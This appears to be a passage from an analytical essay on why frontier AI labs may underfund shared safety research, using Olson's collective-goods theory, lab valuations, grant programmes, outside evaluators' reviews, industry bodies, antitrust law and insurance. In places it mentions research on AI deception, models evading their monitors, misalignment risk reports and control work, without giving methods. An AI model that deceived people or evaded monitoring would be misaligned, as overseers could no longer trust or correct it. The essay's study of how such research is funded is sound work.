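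The leaders' stakes have grown anyway. Caproasia puts Anthropic's February 2026 valuation at $380 billion, about a quarter of its value at the offer price in November. The market has been growing so fast that entrants could win customers without shrinking the leaders' business. This may change as cheap models improve. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, as saying that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. But competition would have to cut Anthropic's value by 43 percent before a $1 billion programme that lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points stopped paying for itself.

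New entrants probably weaken the privileged-group argument mainly by adding danger. In May, Amodei estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not specifically test hacking, so the release does not prove Amodei wrong, but it suggests that any lead could be short.

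The companies behind such models have little money for safety research. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. These companies can use published research instead, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so each dollar a leading lab spends on research provides less protection.

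### Some research, but how much?

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, may have a larger stake than Anthropic. Caproasia valued Alphabet at $4.7 trillion in April. With Anthropic at $1.75 trillion and OpenAI at its target of $1.25 trillion, the total is $7.7 trillion, of which Alphabet accounts for 61 percent. If a catastrophe would destroy all three companies, and research had the square-root returns of the earlier four-lab example, Alphabet acting alone would fund 37 percent of the amount of research that would be best for the three together. If its search and advertising businesses would survive, its share of the loss would be much smaller, and so would the amount of research it funded.

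The shortfall is far greater once everyone else's losses are included. The world produces a little over $100 trillion of goods and services a year, judging by Epoch AI's figures for spending on AI data centres. If a catastrophe cost one year's output, Alphabet would bear less than 5 percent of the loss. It would then fund about 0.2 percent of the research that would be best for the world on the same square-root curve, or nearly 5 percent if the value of research rose with the logarithm of spending. A catastrophe that killed large numbers of people would widen the gap.

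The condition for getting some research funded is much easier to meet. A programme as large as Sematech pays for itself if it lowers Anthropic's chance of ruin by one in 8,750, or Alphabet's by one in 23,500. A leading lab that funded nothing would therefore have to think catastrophe extremely unlikely, expect research to barely reduce the risk, fear that the work would make it fall behind its competitors, or be waiting for another lab to pay.

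## What individual labs fund and publish

The leading labs pay for some shared safety research on their own. They publish papers, give away software, make grants to outside researchers and let outsiders examine their models. The grants are small compared with what the labs spend on their own work, and much of that work stays inside the companies.

### Papers and tools

An AI classifier run on every title and abstract identified 2,328 AI safety papers accepted by the three largest machine-learning conferences between 2019 and mid-2026. Over that period, safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. Of the safety papers, 107 had at least one Google DeepMind author, 74 had one from OpenAI and 51 had one from Anthropic. Together the three labs worked on at most a tenth of the total, since some papers may be counted for more than one lab. Their share of all safety research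 is probably higher, because labs publish a lot of their work directly on their own websites.

Between January 2022 and July 2024, the three labs published 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents or misuse, or between two and three a month. This count includes papers regardless of where they appeared.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at a wider range of topics in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and paid less attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias.

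Some of the labs' software is a very pure example of a collective good. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program that has one AI model hold test conversations with another and looks for deception and other misbehaviour. Anthropic had already run it on 14 models, including several from competitors. A rival can use Petri to make its own models safer, which a lab worried about other labs' accidents should want.

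Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) is a set of more than 400 tools for splitting the internal activity of Google's open Gemma models into pieces that people can interpret. Making them took about 15 percent as much computing power as training one of the larger Gemma models. Few university groups could have paid for that much computing power, and the tools had no obvious commercial use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025), a pair of free models that check text against a safety policy, is more useful to companies that moderate content than to people trying to prevent a catastrophe.

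### Money for outsiders

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Universities, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for $150,000 fellowships, half for living costs and half for research. Five months later, OpenAI dissolved the "superalignment" team that had set up the programme.

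Some of the money Anthropic spends on outside researchers goes to people who may later join it. Its fellowship, announced in December 2024, offered 10 to 15 researchers six months of full-time safety work supervised by Anthropic staff. Each fellow was to receive $2,100 a week, plus about $10,000 a month for computing and other research costs. At those rates, a group of 15 would cost about $1.7 million, not counting the supervisors' time. Anthropic has since raised the pay and hired several of the fellows.

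The third programme is a joint one. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (11 June 2026) announces up to $10 million for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents from different organisations interact. Its partners are two philanthropic organisations, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation, and ARIA, a British government research agency. Google's charity, Google.org, also supports the call. The announcement gives only a total, so Google DeepMind's share could be large or small.

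Researchers could apply to build simulated marketplaces for testing agents, study how networks of agents fail, stress-test systems for establishing an agent's identity and reputation, or develop ways to monitor agents in use. Granted AI's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists grants of up to $300,000 and grants of $300,000 to $1 million, both for one or two years. The total funding would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000.

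Multi-agent safety is a reasonable place to look for undersupply. Only 45 of the 2,328 conference papers were about it, compared with 657 on interpretability. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, the co-funder justifies the funding call by saying that market forces will deal with some of these problems and others will "fall through the gaps". Google also has a commercial interest in multi-agent safety, since it sells AI agents and customers won't let them trade with strangers' agents if the results are chaotic.

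None of these programmes is a demanding test of Olson's argument. If Google's parent company, Alphabet, had paid the whole $10 million, the research would have been worth the money to Alphabet if it lowered the company's chance of ruin by one in 470,000. Anthropic spent about as much on computing every two and a quarter hours in the third quarter of 2026. Almost any motive, including generosity, could explain sums this small, and they are weak evidence of whether a lab would pay for a programme a hundred times larger.

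### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can't examine an unreleased model, or how a lab uses it internally, unless the lab gives them access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI systems, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might start to operate outside the companies' control.

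In autumn 2026 labs gave outside organizations much more access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun using its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors do. It also gave them company computers and workspace, and it cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in the Japanese press. Anthropic can still redact confidential details. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for each to work inside the company within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

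Unlike a $10 million grant, giving evaluators access takes up senior staff's time, creates another way for secrets to leak, and may produce an embarrassing verdict. How much this access helps rivals is less clear. Evaluators who learn how to assess one lab can use the same methods at the next, and regulators can ask other companies to allow the same access. But a finding that Anthropic's monitoring has a weakness mainly helps Anthropic.

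Rivalry also limits what evaluators can share. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public and other labs could not see it. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Giving evaluators more access may make this problem worse, because the more they see of how a lab builds its models, the more they learn that a competitor could use.

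### What safety research costs the labs

Anthropic has published one of the few hard figures on spending. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that safety research took about 6 percent of the computing power counted in a week of July 2026, close to the 5 percent that Gan's race model assumes. According to the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026), Anthropic added that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training frontier models, so the percentage doesn't measure total effort.

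If safety research also took 6 percent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter, it used almost $600 million. The sum is smaller if the percentage applies only to computing for research and development. Either way, it is probably far more than Anthropic gives to outsiders in grants. However, the 6 percent figure doesn't separate safety research that Anthropic publishes from safety research it keeps private, and only published research can help its rivals.

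In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to its superalignment team, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research.

Most other figures are guesses. The *Safety Research Allocation Model*, a web page with no clear method, estimates that AI labs spent $400–700 million on safety in 2024. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called investment in safety roles a rounding error compared with spending on more powerful models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that the company's staff working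 on the long-term risks of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

These numbers are hard to compare, even when they are accurate, because definitions of safety work differ. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, could count as safety work or as product development. A lab could therefore report a much larger safety budget by reclassifying the engineers who do this training, without changing what they do.

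### Whether the labs with most to lose give most

The labs' funding does not fit the simplest version of Olson's theory, in which the lab that values shared research most funds all of it and the others fund none. The table compares how much each leading lab, or its parent company, is worth with two measures of what the lab does. The last column gives the overall score from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators.

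| Lab | Value, $ trillion | Share of the three values | Conference safety papers | Share of the three counts | Index score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 4.7 | 61% | 107 | 46% | 2.01 |
| Anthropic | 1.75 | 23% | 51 | 22% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.25 | 16% | 74 | 32% | 2.28 |

The lab with the richest owner contributes the most papers, but the others also contribute many. This is closer to the four-lab example with rising costs, in which every lab contributes. I would not rely on the resemblance, though, because the labs publish differently. Google DeepMind has long published at academic conferences in all its research areas, while Anthropic was founded in 2021 and publishes much of its work on its own website.

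The index gives the reverse order. Anthropic ranks first and leads in five of the six areas, although its valuation in February was less than a tenth of Alphabet's in April. Most of the indicators concern a company's own conduct, such as its policy on whistleblowers. Only two directly cover technical safety research and support for outside researchers. Both fall under "existential safety", where Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and Google DeepMind a D.

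The other six companies (Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) all failed in that area, as one would expect of smaller labs and fast followers under Olson's theory. Of the six, only Meta took part in METR's assessment early in the year. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

A small stake can't be the whole explanation, though. Meta is one of the world's most valuable companies, and at the end of 2025 its AI lab had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic. Alibaba and xAI also have rich owners. Some followers may not be free riding, because they may see no need for the research and would contribute nothing even if every other lab stopped funding it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI, and Z.ai leaves its strategy for existential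 safety to the government.

These measures leave out one contribution that followers make. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released models that anyone can download, though not for the purpose of helping safety research. Academic safety researchers rely heavily on such models because they can inspect and alter them.

### What METR's review can show about the total

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither.

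Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk in July had been low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

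METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 risk report and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. There, METR agreed that the risk from July's models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

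If the risk is low because models lack certain abilities, the risk will rise as models gain those abilities unless safety methods improve. The lab with the best score in the index can't yet show convincingly that its models are safe, and better methods for showing this would be useful to every other lab. The reviews are therefore good evidence that more research is needed.

They are weaker evidence that labs are underinvesting. A shortfall means that more research would be worth more than it cost, as in the invented example with four labs. METR was judging the strength of an argument, which can be weak because nobody knows how to strengthen it, however much they spend, or because a lab hasn't applied existing methods, a failure of adoption rather than supply. A favourable review would not have proved that supply was adequate either, since a careless rival could still cause the accident.

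A direct test would be to measure what an additional dollar of funding buys. Google DeepMind and its partners expected to name their grant winners in autumn 2026, and the proposals they reject may be better evidence than the ones they fund. If many of the rejected proposals were good, and each cost less than the value of the risk it would remove, there would clearly be a funding shortfall. Another place to look is research on "control", which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. Only nine of the 2,328 conference papers are on control, though labs publish some of this work elsewhere.

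### Other reasons to give research away

A lab might publish for reasons other than fear of a catastrophe. For example, it might worry that a rival's frightening failure will put customers off AI altogether. It would then share its safety findings and keep its capability findings secret. Olson's argument applies to lost sales as well as to a catastrophe, so the lab would still spend too little on safety research.

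The reasoning fails where customers can see the difference. Much practical safety work adjusts which requests a model refuses, and a customer can check in a minute whether one model refuses what another will do. The customer doesn't care whether the model is unable to help or unwilling. A lab that handles refusals well wins business, so this kind of safety is part of product quality, and the lab has a reason to keep its method to itself. This objection is somewhat weaker now that labs have taken up problems such as deception and the monitoring of agents, which customers find much harder to judge.

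Safety research can also turn out to be more valuable to a business than anyone expected. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to help make AI safe. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT, and every leading lab adopted the technique. Publishing the paper helped competitors, but a theory that counts only the safety benefits of safety research would leave out most of the paper's effects.

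Recruitment explains some of the giving, especially the fellowships, which let Anthropic watch people work for months before deciding whom to hire. It can't explain why a lab would give competitors a free testing tool after the researchers who built it have joined the lab, unless the publicity attracts other researchers.

Reputation is harder to assess. An analysis from Fudan University reports that observers connected Anthropic's safety campaigning with its plans to sell shares, because the company called for the industry to slow down while hurrying to go public itself. Yet Anthropic's prospectus doesn't seem to present safety as a selling point. Mowshowitz concluded that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and trying to sound normal. This seems to count against the idea that Anthropic campaigned for safety to impress investors, since they are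 the prospectus's intended readers.

Regulation explains another part of what labs publish. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Laws that require a lab to describe its precautions don't require it to fund a graduate student or release software. Meanwhile, the four leading American developers in the index have diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models become too dangerous, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Labs have kept publishing research while weakening their pledges to pause, which fits Olson's distinction between goods that rivals can share and goods that one rival can take from another.

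The remaining explanation is conviction. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin, by listing steps that had cost Anthropic money. They include strict filters against biological weapons, support for a California safety law, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei acknowledged that a cynic could find an ulterior motive for each. Calvin's own list included Anthropic's enormous computing deals and its withdrawal of unilateral promises to slow down.

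Few of Amodei's examples are research that rivals can use, but they make it harder to believe that Anthropic considers only its profits. The gift could matter most, since five percent of Anthropic was worth about $87 billion after its first day of trading. If the fund spent 1 percent of that on safety research, it would be spending many times more than all the grant programmes described above.

A lab that funds safety research out of conviction doesn't strictly contradict Olson's theory, because he defines the largest member as the one that values the good most, whatever its reasons. But it changes what one can infer from the industry's concentration. If Anthropic funds research because of its founders' beliefs, a market with three equally large labs run by other people might produce much less. Meta's record suggests that size alone doesn't lead a lab to hold those beliefs.

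The best evidence of a lab's motives would be whether it cuts safety research when its rivals spend more. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team in May 2024, just after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken second place to products, and later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had active programmes when the team was dissolved, so OpenAI could have been free riding, but the resignations and Leike's complaint suggest other reasons.

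## Joint funding, joint bodies and antitrust law

Any leading lab could pay for a $10 million grant programme alone, but a programme that costs billions may need several funders. Suppose again that a catastrophe would destroy Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the valuations used earlier, research that lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $4.7 billion to Alphabet's owners, $1.75 billion to Anthropic's and $1.25 billion to OpenAI's, or $7.7 billion in total. If the research costs less than $4.7 billion, Alphabet gains by paying for all of it. If it costs between $4.7 billion and $7.7 billion, no company gains by paying alone, but all three can gain by sharing the cost. They are then one of Olson's intermediate groups, and get the research only if they can agree on who pays.

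The three companies may find it easier to agree on a more expensive programme. If the research costs $6 billion, Alphabet and Anthropic can profitably pay for it without OpenAI, so OpenAI has a reason to refuse and wait. If it costs $7 billion, no two of the companies would profit from paying for it without the third, so a company that refuses to pay gets nothing.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In October 2023 the founders announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, together with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund pays independent researchers. Its first priority was new ways to test models for dangerous abilities, and by 2025 it was asking for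 proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. The donors announced only a total, so it isn't clear whether the companies with the most to lose made the largest contributions.

The fund shows that rivals can pay for research together, but it is a weak test of whether they can solve the problem of an intermediate group, because in the example above Alphabet would need partners only for a programme about 470 times as large. The founders may have wanted joint sponsorship for other reasons. For example, a researcher who finds a fault in one lab's model is more credible if the money doesn't come only from that lab's competitors.

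Members also agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, though *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* notes that the Forum has published very little about how this works. The paper argues that labs could do more by dealing with each other directly, because they could then make binding commitments and exchange technical expertise. In summer 2025, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results.

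A swap like this avoids some of the bargaining that Olson worried about. The labs have no bill to divide, and each can see whether the other has done its part. But a swap works best between labs with similar things to offer, and labs cannot easily use one to fund a large shared facility.

### Standards without penalties

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying its funding should be "substantial" and would probably come mostly from industry, because testing needs expensive staff and computing power. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the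 idea with Anthropic and Google.

The three companies had wanted the federal government to oversee the new body. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They apparently had not launched it by early December.

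The labs' tentative name for the body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would support outside testing before a model's release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also specify how labs should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made. The working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department already has a centre that tests some models, but part of the group doubts that the centre has enough resources. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the labs have not said how the authority would enforce its rules.

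On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of protection that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks other systems;
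2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements, and Gan points out that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a regulator but were willing to sign the accord, which suggests that it attracted a wide membership partly because it commits members to so little.

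Of these arrangements, only the Forum's fund exists to pay for research. The accord and the planned authority set standards or check whether companies meet them. The authority might produce some research if it does its own testing, because it would have to develop methods that other testers could copy.

Standards can still affect how much labs spend on research. A lab that must convince an outside auditor that its model isn't deceiving anyone has a reason to pay for better ways of detecting deception. Standards can also get labs to adopt techniques that a rival has already published. But both effects are weaker if a lab loses nothing by failing an audit.

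### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A lab that funds and publishes research on its own makes no such agreement, so the law is hardly an obstacle to a privileged group. It matters much more to an intermediate group, whose members have to bargain.

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint research. If the partners notify the government, anyone who later sues them successfully can recover only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Congress passed this law three years before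 chip makers founded Sematech.

The protection covers joint research, but generally not an agreement to restrict what each partner does in its own laboratories. Three AI labs could therefore use it to study deception together, but not to promise each other that they will train smaller models.

The European Union also treats joint research favourably. According to a 2023 EU regulation quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, cooperation is expected to bring the most progress when partners contribute complementary skills or assets. The regulation automatically exempts many research agreements from the ban on anticompetitive agreements, but competitors qualify only if their combined market share is 25 percent or less. Above that, they have to judge for themselves whether the agreement benefits consumers, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves enough competition in place.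 American guidelines offered a similar safe zone below a 20 percent market share, and a separate one for research when at least three comparable rival efforts existed, until the agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024.

The leading labs are probably too large for the European exemption. By Menlo Ventures' estimate, Anthropic alone is well over its market-share limit, although a court or regulator could define the market differently. Market concentration makes a lab more likely to fund shared research, but it also makes it harder for several labs to be sure they can legally fund it together.

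*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* identifies four antitrust concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets, and sharing commercially sensitive information. Joint safety research mainly raises the last of these. A report on how a model evaded its monitors could reveal what an unreleased product can do, and labs that pool computers for safety tests may learn about each other's capacity plans. Labs can reduce this risk by working through an intermediary or publishing the results. An agreement to pause is much riskier because it directly restricts output.

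*Buist v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026, illustrates the difference. Four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Their case relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers cite this sequence as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway, but they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

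A sincere concern for safety may not be much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to argue that agencies shouldn't trade off competition against other social benefits. Labs doing joint research need the safety argument less, because they can say they are producing knowledge that none of them would have paid for alone.

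Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a special exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can already issue business review letters, which tell companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller similarly argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

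The labs' wish to coordinate a slowdown may have made officials more suspicious of cooperation in general. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Officials might be more receptive to a modest request to share research costs if labs made that request on its own.

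I doubt antitrust law is the main reason joint funding has been so small. The Forum has run its fund openly since 2023, and Sematech spent 20 times as much every year. But a company may avoid even lawful cooperation if it fears years in court. This fear matters most for close technical work, which requires labs to reveal more than a joint grant does.

### When the leaders write the rules

Smaller developers instead worry that the law will let the leading labs cooperate too much. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. One of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

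A standard can keep out newcomers even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose a standard requires $50 million of testing for every new frontier model. That is 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a lab that earns $50 billion, but 50 percent for a start-up that earns $100 million. The start-up may give up even if its model would have been safe.

Olson's distinction between inclusive and exclusive goods implies that leading labs benefit when a new developer adopts safety techniques or helps pay for research, but lose when it takes their customers. Their interests in safety and in keeping customers both favour setting strict standards for newcomers, because a strict rule may prevent an accident and also remove a competitor, but these interests conflict when the labs decide whether to give research away. Left to themselves, leading labs may therefore impose too many rules on others and share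 too little research.

Strict rules may still serve safety. A careless newcomer is a real danger to the other labs, and standards that it could ignore wouldn't remove that danger. The standards authority's planners already face this problem. According to 李, they don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though these developers could come under the standards once their models are capable enough. Some people in the industry nonetheless fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that open developers will have little say in its rules.

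The labs could reduce the danger by giving smaller developers votes, letting them appeal to someone outside the industry, and paying for tests from a common fund. Research that anyone can read raises much less concern, because it lowers a newcomer's costs. Joint research that members kept to themselves would be a club good and could widen their lead.

### Ways to make others pay

A joint body has to decide how much each member owes. The table shows three ways to divide the programme's $6 billion cost, with shares in billions of dollars. The second way uses Epoch AI's estimates of the three labs' computing power at the end of 2025.

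| | Alphabet | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the research to the owners | 4.70 | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Equal fees | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Fees in proportion to computing power | 2.10 | 1.58 | 2.31 |
| Fees in proportion to company value | 3.66 | 1.36 | 0.97 |

Only fees based on company value leave all three labs better off. Fees based on computing power would charge OpenAI nearly twice what the research is worth to it, though they may seem fairer because they charge a lab for the danger it creates. Fees based on sales, like Sematech's, would be awkward because Google bundles much of its AI with other products, so its bill could be small even though it has the largest stake.

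Scaling each lab's fee to its stake in the research removes what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the small, and it keeps small labs from paying more than they benefit. It doesn't prevent free riding, because a lab that doesn't join can still read the results.

Compulsory membership addresses free riding. FINRA can charge its members and discipline them because federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join, and a government agency supervises FINRA. The planned AI authority would copy FINRA's functions without this legal backing. Its founders could try to penalise developers who refuse to join, for example by persuading cloud companies not to rent them computers. But competitors who organise a refusal to deal with a rival risk being sued for an illegal boycott. A government would therefore probably have to make membership compulsory, and an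 American law would not cover most Chinese developers.

Scaled fees and compulsory membership don't make labs take into account what everyone else would lose. Public grants can reflect those losses, because taxpayers are among the people the research protects. But as in the earlier model of givers with limited budgets, companies that already fund research may cut their contributions by the amount they are taxed to pay for the grants. A tax on companies or people who weren't contributing adds to total funding.

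A government could instead pay part of a lab's research bill. In the original four-lab example, the largest lab, which gets 40 percent of the benefit, bought 16 units instead of the ideal 100. With a 60 percent subsidy, each unit costs the lab 0.4 instead of 1, and it buys 100. If the lab gets only 4 percent of the benefit to the whole world, it needs a 96 percent subsidy to buy the best amount for everyone. In both cases, the right subsidy equals the share of the benefit that goes to others.

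Such a subsidy removes the shortfall that Olson predicted, but officials would have to decide what counts as shared safety research. With a 96 percent subsidy, a lab would have a strong incentive to relabel product development as safety work. The government could require labs to publish the subsidized work, so that competitors could at least use it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a less direct method, in which the government would require the few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic accidents, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The requirement would not cover routine losses, and a lab could not meet it with an insurer that it alone owned. The paper's author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

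Suppose three labs share a mutual insurer, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of an accident that would cost the insurer $100 billion. A $500 million research project would cut each lab's chance by a quarter for one year. That would reduce expected claims by $250 million per lab, so no lab would fund the project alone. But the mutual would save $750 million, so it can fund the project and still lower everyone's premiums. In Olson's notation, the mutual's *F* is 1 because it receives the whole benefit of fewer insured losses. The mutual serves as a joint research venture, and the labs don't have to negotiate over each new project.

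A mutual could also make adopting a technique a condition of cover, whereas a lab that publishes a technique cannot require others to use it. The mutual would need this power because insured labs no longer bear the full cost of their accidents and so have less reason to prevent them. The paper cites insurers that have audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but also insurers that underpriced risks to win business. It argues for a single specialised insurer partly to avoid such underpricing.

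The mutual would still consider only the losses it might have to pay. If a catastrophe did $5 trillion of damage and the policy covered $100 billion, the mutual would have a financial reason to prevent only 2 percent of the loss, and no policy can compensate people for human extinction. The mutual could also have the same problem as a club of leading labs. If the law required newcomers to buy insurance and the leading labs owned the only insurer, they would set the price of entry for competitors.
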